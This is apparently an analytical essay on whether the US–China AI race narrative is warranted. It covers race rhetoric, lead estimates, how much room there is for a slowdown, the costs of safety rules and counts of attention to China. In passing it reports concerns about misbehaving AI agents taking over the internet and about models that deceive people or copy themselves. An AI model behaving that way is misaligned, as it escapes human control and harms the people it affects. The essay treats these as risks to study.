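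Anyone who argues that safety rules would let China take the lead needs to estimate how much delay the rules would cause. If Chinese models are six months behind, a two-week safety test can't give China the lead, however dangerous China is. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, like the one in Amodei's proposals for legislation, might use up a noticeable part of that gap. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help companies because clear rules reduce uncertainty, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. Economists who reviewed that research found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is encouraging, but car makers and power companies compete on a slower timescale than AI laboratories do.

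### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that the narrative of a race carries risks beyond those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) added that even a "mere narrative" makes precautions and international cooperation less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggested that American fears of a future under Chinese AI could themselves be dangerous if they fed the sense of an arms race.

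Talk of an AI race can help bring one about. If an American official says that the United States must dominate AI, officials in Beijing who want to go faster can quote the statement, and those who want safeguards find it harder to argue for them. If China then speeds up, officials in Washington who wanted to race can point to China. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the measures each country takes to protect itself look threatening to the other. Arbel and Tokson borrow the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it.

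The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Sacks, the New America researcher, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in summer 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, stating in the first line that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting remarked that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. This is what the theory predicts, but it is only one remark, and Sacks already doubted that rivalry was the right way to think about AI. The remark also doesn't establish that any Chinese policy changed.

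Abiri finds what he calls a comparable, though not identical, tendency in Beijing's policy. In July 2023 China issued rules for generative AI that were looser than the draft. They no longer required companies to obtain a licence in advance, though they kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri connects this with the Party's language of competition, such as Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. He admits that the evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders can't see how Beijing makes its decisions. A government that wanted economic growth might have loosened the rules even without American talk of a race. Xi's language also makes it harder to argue that Americans invented the rivalry, although he was speaking about AI in general and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about superintelligence.

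The better-documented examples of this mechanism involve American hawks using Chinese announcements, whereas the participant in Shanghai feared that Chinese hawks would use an American one. Beijing's 2017 plan alarmed American defence contractors within months, and Sacks, the White House adviser, used DeepSeek's R1 as a new argument against regulation.

It is also hard to separate the effects of American rhetoric from those of American policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation, which could spread to places such as the Taiwan Strait. According to Phenomenal World, the Biden-era chip restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. If the controls provoked China more than the rhetoric did, American politicians could stop using the word "race" without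 much effect in Beijing.

The critics' claim that American rhetoric pushes China into a race is also in tension with their claim that China isn't racing to AGI, after nearly a decade of such rhetoric. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. Both claims can be true if the rhetoric works slowly, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. But evidence that China isn't racing also weakens the case that American rhetoric pushes it to do so.

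When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Transformer reported in the same article that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks about AI. The race narrative had therefore exposed a senator to attack for supporting cooperation, but it had not stopped the administration from considering it.

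### The critics' own interests

Like Transformer, Rendall and colleagues accept that some promoters of the race narrative probably believe it. Amodei is a plausible example. He has warned about China for years in ways that suit Anthropic, but in September 2026 he also called for a slowdown that could cost the company money. Sincere people can still be mistaken, so neither sincerity nor self-interest is much evidence about whether China is a threat.

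The critics have funders and aims too. Transformer discloses that the foundation that funds it also funds some of the thinking behind the chip controls and the centre where the article's author works, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Judging by funding alone, a reader would have expected Transformer to defend the thinking behind the export controls, but it published an attack on it. That speaks well of Transformer, but it also suggests that funding is an unreliable guide to what people will say, which should count in favour of some of the people it criticises.

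Critics who say the China threat is overemphasised may be motivated more by policy aims than by money. AI Now wants stricter rules for large technology companies. Responsible Statecraft, which accuses the industry of having "weaponized" the race with China to avoid regulation, belongs to a think tank that campaigns for a less militarised foreign policy. Anyone who wants American AI safety laws has a reason to play China down, because competition with China is among the most common objections to such laws.

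Supporters of regulation also use opposite claims about China for the same purpose. Navigating AI Risks argued that the American lead was large enough to leave room for guardrails, while Abiri argues that no American lead lasts, so it makes no sense to give up guardrails for one. It would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring the evidence because of this difference. Navigating AI Risks was writing in the early days of ChatGPT and Abiri after DeepSeek, and each had evidence for the gap they described. It would be just as unfair to accuse companies of ignoring the evidence because they draw opposite conclusions about chip sales from the same threat.

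## The case that China's central place in the debate is warranted

Some people who worry about AI safety think China belongs at the centre of the debate, whether or not any company gains from it. Nearly all the developers at or near the frontier are American or Chinese, and by most estimates the Chinese ones are only months behind. They argue that the United States can't slow down much without risking so short a lead, so any plan to make AI safer has to take account of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in terms of war in 2024, and Dario Amodei used it in September 2026 to limit his own proposal for a slowdown.

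### What Aschenbrenner thought a lead would buy

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition with weapons twenty or thirty years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in under ten years. He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems improved themselves fast enough.

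The usual term for this is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the argument for racing looks simple but rests on several premises, the first being that such a technology is possible. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires a long enough lead. The coalition was decades ahead of Iraq, and a lead of a few months in AI would be equivalent to that only if AI sped up weapons research enormously and factories could build the new weapons before the rival caught up.

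Aschenbrenner expected Western laboratories to be well ahead by default, but he thought China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms or a finished model. China could already make chips of the generation of Nvidia's A100, at two or three times the cost for the same performance. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has. He also thought American laboratories guarded their secrets too badly to keep Chinese spies out. His argument about chips looks weaker now. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that Huawei would supply computing capacity equal to only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Aschenbrenner had called it an open question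 how many chips China could make, and so far the quantity seems to have mattered more than the quality.

His argument about safety matters most to the AI safety community. He thought that developers might have to pause for, say, six months while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, to make sure they could still control them. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it for such a pause, but a country with a two-month lead would have no margin. He doubted that a treaty would help, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He thought the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

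One can accept most of this without wanting to develop AI faster. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the laboratories had to fix their security and that Aschenbrenner's path was risky. But he thought that path would end in disaster too often, since everyone loses if the winner hasn't learned to control what it builds. A lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to work on control.

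### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei now wants to use some of it to slow down. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about safety. But he believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it helps build its successors, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

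But he also argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because beyond that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed would pull ahead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that these projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If those risks didn't materialise, the projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

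Suppose the leader is L months ahead and a slowdown delays each of its later advances in capability by S months. If the follower continues at the same speed, the remaining lead is L − S. A leader that starts eight months ahead would still be five months ahead after a three-month delay, level with the follower after an eight-month delay, and four months behind after a twelve-month delay.

But nobody knows L exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be four, eight or twelve months, which still averages eight. A slowdown of three months is safe in every case. A slowdown of six months leaves the leader two months ahead on average, but with a one-in-three chance of falling two months behind. Someone who regards falling behind as a catastrophe will therefore plan for a lead of four months, which leaves half as much room for a slowdown as a known lead of eight. Better measurement could restore some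 of that room even if it didn't change the average estimate, but it may be hard to get. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier.

Whether the delay recurs also matters. If two new models a year triggered the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's later proposals, and companies couldn't use the time for other work, they would lose four to six months a year. An eight-month lead would then be gone within two years unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

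The year or two that Amodei would like is also longer than most estimates of the lead. By his own rule, the United States would have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China, and he proposes trying both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He also proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express).

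The measures that widen the lead may make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. That outcome disappears from the model when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. An agreement would also be hard to verify. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one used to answer routine questions.

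President Trump agrees with Amodei that the lead matters, but is unwilling to give up any of it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The subtraction can't settle this disagreement, because it gives only the most that the leader can slow down without falling behind. How much of that to use depends on how dangerous one thinks it is to carry on at full speed.

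### When the follower learns from the leader

The example assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk doubts this in its essay on what a slowdown would do to Chinese AI. It compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. The laboratories train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training materials months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without any of this.

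If a leader who is L months ahead slows down by S months, and this also delays the follower by F months, the remaining lead is L − S + F. With an eight-month lead and a six-month slowdown, the leader ends up two months ahead if the follower isn't delayed, and five months ahead if the follower is delayed by three. ChinaTalk expects the two delays to roughly cancel out if American companies wait longer to release finished models, since Chinese laboratories would have to wait just as long for new models to copy. But later releases would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because companies could still use the unreleased models to build better ones. Limits on compute or on automated research would slow down development itself, and ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but not all of it.

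*America First*, in mtslive, makes a similar argument but describes it as speculation. ChinaTalk has more evidence, though still not much, for its estimate of what Chinese laboratories gain from American ones. If that estimate is even half right, Amodei's limit is too strict.

### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

Safety rules might also cause so little delay that a short lead could easily absorb it, as Scott Alexander argued in November 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that America had about a tenfold advantage in compute, which he thought was worth one to two years. He then estimated the cost of the bills under discussion, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause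 mass casualties.

Two nonprofits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allowed $25 million for a company to run its own tests and guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for rules that safety advocates might seek next, requiring outside audits and chips that report their location. With all these requirements in force, an American model that would have been ten times bigger than China's best would be about 9.8 times bigger.

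If a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and equal multiples of compute give equal amounts of time, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander also considered that he might be badly wrong, and that there might be ten rules that each added 10 per cent. By the same conversion, those would shorten the lead by five to ten months, which is enough to matter.

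Alexander thought chip sales to China would affect the American lead far more than safety rules would. The Institute for Progress had projected that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, and that smuggling at the usual rate would reduce this to 10 times. Openly selling China advanced chips would reduce it to about twice as much, which he estimated was a lead of only four to seven months. He therefore found it odd that David Sacks and others opposed safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales there. He added that some safety rules might even help the United States, since a data centre secured against a rogue AI is also harder for Chinese spies to break into.

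Alexander's figures are a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would give China the lead. They are a weaker answer when the same objection is raised to Amodei's later proposals, which would slow AI development on purpose. Alexander wrote that the threat from China would become a relevant objection if rules became strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps around the time China solved its chip shortage, which he expected in the 2030s. Strong rules are now under discussion, although China is still short of chips.

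### How large a lead would be enough?

People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead, and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She suspects the real answer is "the larger, the better", and notes that Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible. If no lead is ever enough, the United States will never use its lead to slow down, and the need to get ahead first can always be used as an argument against regulation.

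Qian thinks that the trouble is partly psychological. Chinese models have consistently scored lower than American ones over the past year, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She examines six popular reasons for saying so, three of which concern what goes into AI:

- **Talent.** Well-known researchers have returned from America to lead work at Moonshot and Tencent. Qian answers that of every 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is about an eighth of what American ones offer, and the shortage of compute makes it harder to try out new ideas.
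- **Electricity.** Besides the shortage of chips, which makes spare power of little use, Qian points out that China generates less per person than the United States.
- **Data.** People assume that mass surveillance gives China more data to train on. But Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web, and Chinese platforms rarely share data with one another, so laboratories in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, internet. Recent progress also depends more on later stages of training, which need specialised data. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these stages took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and will take 55 per cent by late 2026.

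Her objections on electricity and data are convincing. On talent, she also mentions that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but this could equally be evidence that a small Chinese team can achieve a lot.

The other three reasons are sales, the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy. All three concern what happens after a company has built a model. People who cite them often accept that American models are better, but fear that the United States would lose its only advantage in a slowdown. Qian objects that many of the signs she lists aren't critical to progress at the frontier, and that people often mistake a government plan for an achievement or a few examples for a general pattern. She is clearly right about sales, given how little Chinese AI companies earn. Chinese open-weight models have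 many users abroad, but those users don't give a laboratory more chips. Diffusion is harder to dismiss, because people who emphasise it, such as Farrell Gregory, think the contest is over adoption itself. But a slowdown at the frontier wouldn't stop American companies from adopting existing models, so even Gregory's view doesn't provide much reason to oppose one.

### What defenders can answer

Some defenders have given a rough answer to Qian's question. Aschenbrenner called two years a healthy lead and said that two months left no room for safety. By that standard the United States is well short of a healthy lead, which would explain why he and others keep asking for a larger one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now says that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, but still rejects a pause. Mowshowitz thinks the lead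 is larger than Amodei says.

Defenders can also reply that general benchmarks may hide an important advantage, because a country could be behind on average but ahead in the one ability that decides a conflict. Bauschard, who is sceptical of the race, gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or counter. But rankings can also make China look stronger than it is, as Kimi K3's weak results in cyberattack and defence suggest. American companies also often keep their best models unreleased for months, which makes their lead look smaller than it is.

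Their strongest reply is probably that underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating it. If the United States overestimates China, it may build AI faster than it needed to. If it underestimates China, it may lose its lead for good. This argument supports preparing for a strong China, but it isn't evidence that China is strong. It also holds only if hurrying is fairly safe. Amodei thinks hurrying could produce systems that nobody controls, which might be as hard to reverse as losing the lead. If the leader slows down by only three months because its lead might be just four months, and the lead turns out to have been twelve, it has unnecessarily given up as much as nine months of safety work.

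A larger lead may also create dangers. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner also expected strong incentives for such attacks, but still thought a large lead was the safest course.

### What would tell the sides apart

The new defences against distillation may soon provide some evidence of how much Chinese laboratories depend on American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese laboratories fall from about seven months behind towards thirteen over the next year or so, they probably did depend heavily on American models, and the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei's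 rule suggests. If they keep pace despite effective defences, his rule is closer to the truth. The evidence will be imperfect, because further limits on China's access to chips could widen the gap by themselves and distillers may find ways around the defences.

The dispute over decisive advantage depends on how much a month's lead matters. If AI takes over more of the work of AI research and each month brings larger gains, the same seven-month lead will mean a wider gap in ability, which strengthens Aschenbrenner's argument. The argument weakens if the follower can still defend itself against whatever the leader builds. Tests of particular abilities, such as breaking into a defended network that runs the rival's best models, would be better evidence on this than a general ranking.

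Defenders could also answer Qian by saying in advance how large a lead they would need before accepting a slowdown, and how long a slowdown they would accept. For example, they could say that a nine-month lead would justify three months of extra safety work, and others could then hold them to it.

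## How much attention China receives

Politicians and companies constantly bring up China when they discuss AI policy in Washington. Researchers have counted how often journalists describe AI as a contest, and have categorised what people asked the White House to do about AI, but there seems to be no published count of how many congressional hearings, AI bills or AI safety forum posts mention China. Most claims that China gets too much or too little attention therefore rest on examples.

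### Submissions on the AI Action Plan

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan, but that was only one of the 10,068 submissions the White House received. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, has put them all online. Anyone could search them for the word "China", but nobody seems to have published the results of such a search.

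The closest measure of attention to China is an analysis by topic in the Institute for Progress (IFP) paper *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), which used AI to extract recommendations from public submissions on AI policy. About 93 per cent of the submissions came from individuals, and nearly all of those concerned copyright. IFP found 721 submissions from organisations that probably contained real policy ideas, with 4,784 recommendations between them. Only 194 of these, about 4 per cent, dealt with export controls, the topic most closely tied to China, compared with 1,129 on infrastructure.

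The share of recommendations that appeal to China is probably well above 4 per cent, because sorting them by topic leaves out the reasons people give. OpenAI, for example, cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, a recommendation that would be counted under infrastructure. The share is probably also well below what OpenAI's submission would suggest, since IFP found that frontier developers wrote more about global engagement and deregulation than other organisations did.

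Think tanks brought up China, as companies did. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, three Washington think tanks told the White House that America must stay at the frontier of open-source models in the AI race against China. One was the Center for Democracy and Technology, which is better known for defending civil liberties online.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the same submissions into six worldviews. Their instructions to the model show why it is hard to measure attention to China from such a study. They listed "compete with China" as a typical phrase of accelerationists, who want fast development and little regulation, but told the model to treat talk of a global AI race as a sign of a national security hawk. A company that wanted less regulation so that America could win the race with China might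 get either label, or both, since the model gave most submissions two. Two language models that the researchers compared on the task agreed on about 99 per cent of labels for type of institution but only about 85 per cent of those for worldview.

Carvão and his co-authors also read 45 submissions closely, and these mention China for different purposes that a keyword count would not distinguish. Microsoft listed China with Iran, North Korea and Russia as an adversary to prepare for. Meta argued against limits on exporting open model weights, claiming that they would help China.

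A search for "China" can also miss relevant passages. The Action Plan's first line describes a race for global dominance without naming China, so the search would miss the sentence that troubled the Chinese participant in Shanghai.

### How researchers count talk of competition

The best-known counts come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where some of the officials behind the chip controls had worked. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles that American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then searched for words such as "arms race", "Sputnik" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and found 1,702 uses of what it calls the competition frame, equal to about 1.4 per cent of the AI articles. This was the most common of the four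 frames studied, which included killer robots and mass unemployment, but over 95 per cent of the articles used none of them.

Much of this coverage had little to do with China. The frame includes rivalry between companies, and Google was the organisation mentioned most often in these articles. Foreign governments made up 1.4 per cent of the organisations mentioned. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses of the frame, so about 30 per cent of the coverage was publicity rather than news. The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before Beijing published its AI plan.

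A keyword search is quick and easy to repeat, but 20 characters is only three or four words, so the search misses a sentence saying that Washington and Beijing are each determined to be first in AI. Hand coders can catch such a sentence because they read each article and apply written rules. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) used articles that paid annotators had coded using rules developed with CSET. The annotators found the competition frame in 942 of the 14,072 articles that discussed AI, or 6.7 per cent, which is about five times the rate from the keyword search. The comparison is rough because the two sets of articles differ, but the search probably missed most of what a reader would have noticed.

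Human coders have trouble too. They could apparently tell that an article described a contest without agreeing on where it did so. Pairs of annotators agreed on 97 per cent of the articles that two people coded, and on 87 per cent of the paragraphs. But when only about 7 per cent of items contain the frame, two people who each marked 7 per cent at random would still agree 87 per cent of the time, because both would usually say no. Agreement on articles was therefore much better than chance, but agreement on paragraphs may have been no better than chance if the double-coded ones had the same mix as the rest.

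To detect the competition frame automatically, researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on hand-coded articles and then run it on new ones. This lets them cover far more text, but the classifier learns the annotators' rules and mistakes. Under those rules, a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in speech-recognition contests counts as the competition frame. A sentence about the US-China trade war doesn't, because it isn't about AI. An article can therefore discuss China at length without containing the frame, and one that does contain it may not mention China.

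None of these methods shows by itself whether a writer believes in the race. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of about 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, addressed this by sorting uses of the frame according to whether the writer was urging a change, explaining the state of the world or criticising the frame itself. Most writers were explaining, though the share urging or criticising was growing. Without this sorting, Transformer's attack on the race narrative would count as one of the strongest examples of it. Counting the word "China" has the same problem, because "China is years behind" and "China is about to overtake us" count equally.

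These studies end in 2019 or 2020, before ChatGPT. More recently, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of 12,924 English-language news articles about AI from four regions. North American articles were notably cautious, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for North American news being gloomier in general. The study doesn't count mentions of China, but such counts could mislead in a similar way if they ignore how often the news mentions China in general.

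Counts of how often AI policy mentions China need to be compared with counts for other areas of policy. In *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China*, Zhang and Wang found a surge in China-related legislation of all kinds in the three Congresses that sat from 2017 to early 2023. Any increase in how often AI bills mention China may therefore have little to do with AI.

### Congress

In January 2026 Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, told a hearing that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace", and worried that people kept saying it without a strategy, as reported in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Such talk predates Beijing's AI plan. In the autumn of 2016 Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning against ceding leadership in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments".

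Both US parties cite the AI race with China. Republicans have cited it to support lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it against the Trump administration's decision to let China buy some less advanced chips. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported the same agreement between the parties at another hearing in June.

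China also comes up in Congress as a warning about regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. It groups what people said into recurring ideas, one of which is "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, told senators that something had to be done but cautioned them against adopting "regulations that China has put in place". He was using China as an example of heavy state control, which is a different argument from saying that it is catching up. Thematic analysis is good for identifying such differences, but it doesn't measure what share of the discussion each argument makes up.

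A researcher who wanted a proper count of how often China comes up in congressional hearings on AI would first have to decide which hearings to include. The House has a committee devoted to the Chinese Communist Party, and a speaker at its June 2025 hearing on AI accused the Party of "moving fast and not playing fair" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Foreign Affairs Committee has held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". It would be better to report such hearings separately, because they would raise the total a great deal while showing little about how Congress discusses AI when China isn't already the subject.

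Measures of how much attention China receives also depend on the counting rule. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* counts mentions of AI in the Congressional Record by event, so each event counts once however many times people say the words. By that rule, OpenAI's 30 mentions of China would count as one. This keeps one repetitive speaker from distorting the total, but it also gives a passing remark the same weight as a whole speech about China. A careful study would report both the number of events and the total number of mentions.

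Bills are easier to search. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties organisation, and researchers at Brown University analysed 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decision systems from 2023 to April 2025. Someone could search the same set for China, with separate totals for state and federal bills, since state legislatures don't run foreign policy. Even then, bills often leave out the reasons their supporters give in public. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said America was in an AI arms race with China while his committee was considering a bill on environmental waivers for mineral refineries.

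The evidence on policy circles indicates that competition with China is a standard argument in both parties and among leading AI companies. It doesn't show what share of the AI debate concerns China, or whether that share has grown since DeepSeek.

### The AI safety community

There is even less evidence about how much attention the AI safety community pays to China. No one seems to have published figures on what share of its forum posts, research agendas, grants or survey questions concern China. The LessWrong contributor who accused the forum in 2025 of underrating China relied on a list of quotations, which can show that some people were wrong but not how often China came up.

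One person could make a rough count in a few weeks. They could randomly select 200 LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum posts that discuss AI policy, strategy or forecasts from each year since 2022. They could leave out purely technical posts, such as those on the inner workings of neural networks, which have no reason to mention any country. They would search each post for "China", "Beijing", "DeepSeek" and similar words. Two readers would then mark whether China was a passing mention, part of the argument or the main subject, and whether the author dismissed China, warned of it or criticised talk of a race.

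If 10 per cent of the sampled posts from a year mentioned China, the true share would probably lie between 6 and 14 per cent. A sample of this size could show that the share had risen from 10 to 20 per cent after DeepSeek released R1, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 10 per cent from 13.

Someone who thinks China doesn't matter usually won't write about it, so a count of forum posts that dismiss China would miss many people who hold that view. Looking for posts where the omission affects the argument, such as proposals for a pause that never mention developers outside the West, would partly correct for this. A random sample also gives a post that ten people read the same weight as one that shaped opinion on the forum.

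Grants and surveys are difficult to use as measures of attention to China. A funder's one-line description of a grant might not mention that the work concerns China. A survey that asks when AGI will arrive, but not where, leaves China out, though its designers may have had no view on the matter. Until someone counts how often China is discussed, there will be no count to support claims that the community ignores China or is obsessed with it.

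### Attention and knowledge

People can discuss China often while knowing little about it. In August 2023 Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, wrote to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, about an item in its newsletter that said China had made several efforts to keep its access to chips, including smuggling, buying chips just below the legal limit and investing in its own chip industry. Sourbut asked who this "China" was. Smugglers, companies that buy legal chips and officials who subsidise factories are different people, and he doubted that anyone was coordinating them. He also objected to the newsletter's statement that the United States and China had been competing for chips for years, arguing that Google and Microsoft care much more about each other's supply of chips than about Alibaba's.

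Others thought Sourbut went too far. He had written that nations were not yet meaningful players in AI development, and one reply pointed to export controls and the Taiwanese government's role in founding TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. Sourbut answered that he meant governments had mostly been passive, apart from coarse interventions in the economy. Another reply said that most people reasonably expect a successful American company to benefit the United States through taxes, jobs and strategic assets, even if the government doesn't run it.

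The newsletter's editors agreed with him about the wording and rewrote the passage to say that Nvidia had designed a chip just below the limit to sell legally in China, and that smugglers had brought other chips into the country. They also deleted the sentence about the two countries competing. The new version is more accurate, but it mentions "China" as often as the old one, so a keyword count would not show the change.

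A few months earlier, Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous contributor who writes as someone living in China, had made a more sweeping complaint in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. The post responded to people on LessWrong who took a Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. Lao Mein called the guideline a public relations statement that nobody in China was discussing, and wrote that "no one expressing these views understands China well". Lao Mein argued that rules on domestic AI show that a government worries about stability at home, but are little evidence of whether it would accept limits alongside its rivals. Lao Mein added that most people on China's own AI safety forums were expatriates or lived abroad.

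Several replies questioned how much Lao Mein knew. One complained that the post cited almost no evidence, such as Chinese newspaper articles, for its factual claims. Another commenter, who hadn't lived in China since 2015 and admitted to being more out of touch with it than Lao Mein, said that it is a big country with many opinions, and that a Chinese magazine's interview with them about AI safety had drawn over 100,000 views and only positive comments. A Westerner who had done business in China agreed with most of the post but thought Chinese leaders, many of them engineers, might be unusually open to a technical argument about risk.

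The thread shows that the forum was discussing China well before DeepSeek's R1, and that knowing more about China wouldn't necessarily have led people to rate its AI more highly. Lao Mein reported that people in China were talking about how bad Baidu's chatbot was compared with ChatGPT. A reader who trusted Lao Mein in April 2023 would have concluded that China was less willing to cooperate than optimists hoped and that its models were poor. It was reasonable to think the models were poor at the time, but it would have been a mistake not to revise that view later.

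There is little evidence on how often AI safety writers use Chinese-language sources, but *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) shows what such sources can add. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and Durgin, who is fluent, translated whatever had no English version. They found that computer scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards body had told companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves.

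Lao Mein warned that Chinese scientists know what to write to get published in the West. That may apply to the Peking University paper, but a Chinese technical standard isn't written for Western journals. However, Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged such risks, and they say their search wasn't systematic. They show that some influential people in China hold these views, but not how many.

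One could also count how many posts about China cite a Chinese-language source or a translation of one. That would come closer to measuring knowledge than counting mentions, but it would miss people who live in China and write from experience without adding links.

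## How far Chinese models are behind

On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as the best American models had done four to eight months earlier. Other published figures range from one and a half to nine months, and some give the gap as a percentage instead. Much of the spread comes from what people chose to test and how they converted scores into time.

### The main measurements

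In April 2026 the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found it the most capable Chinese model so far and about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro looked about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

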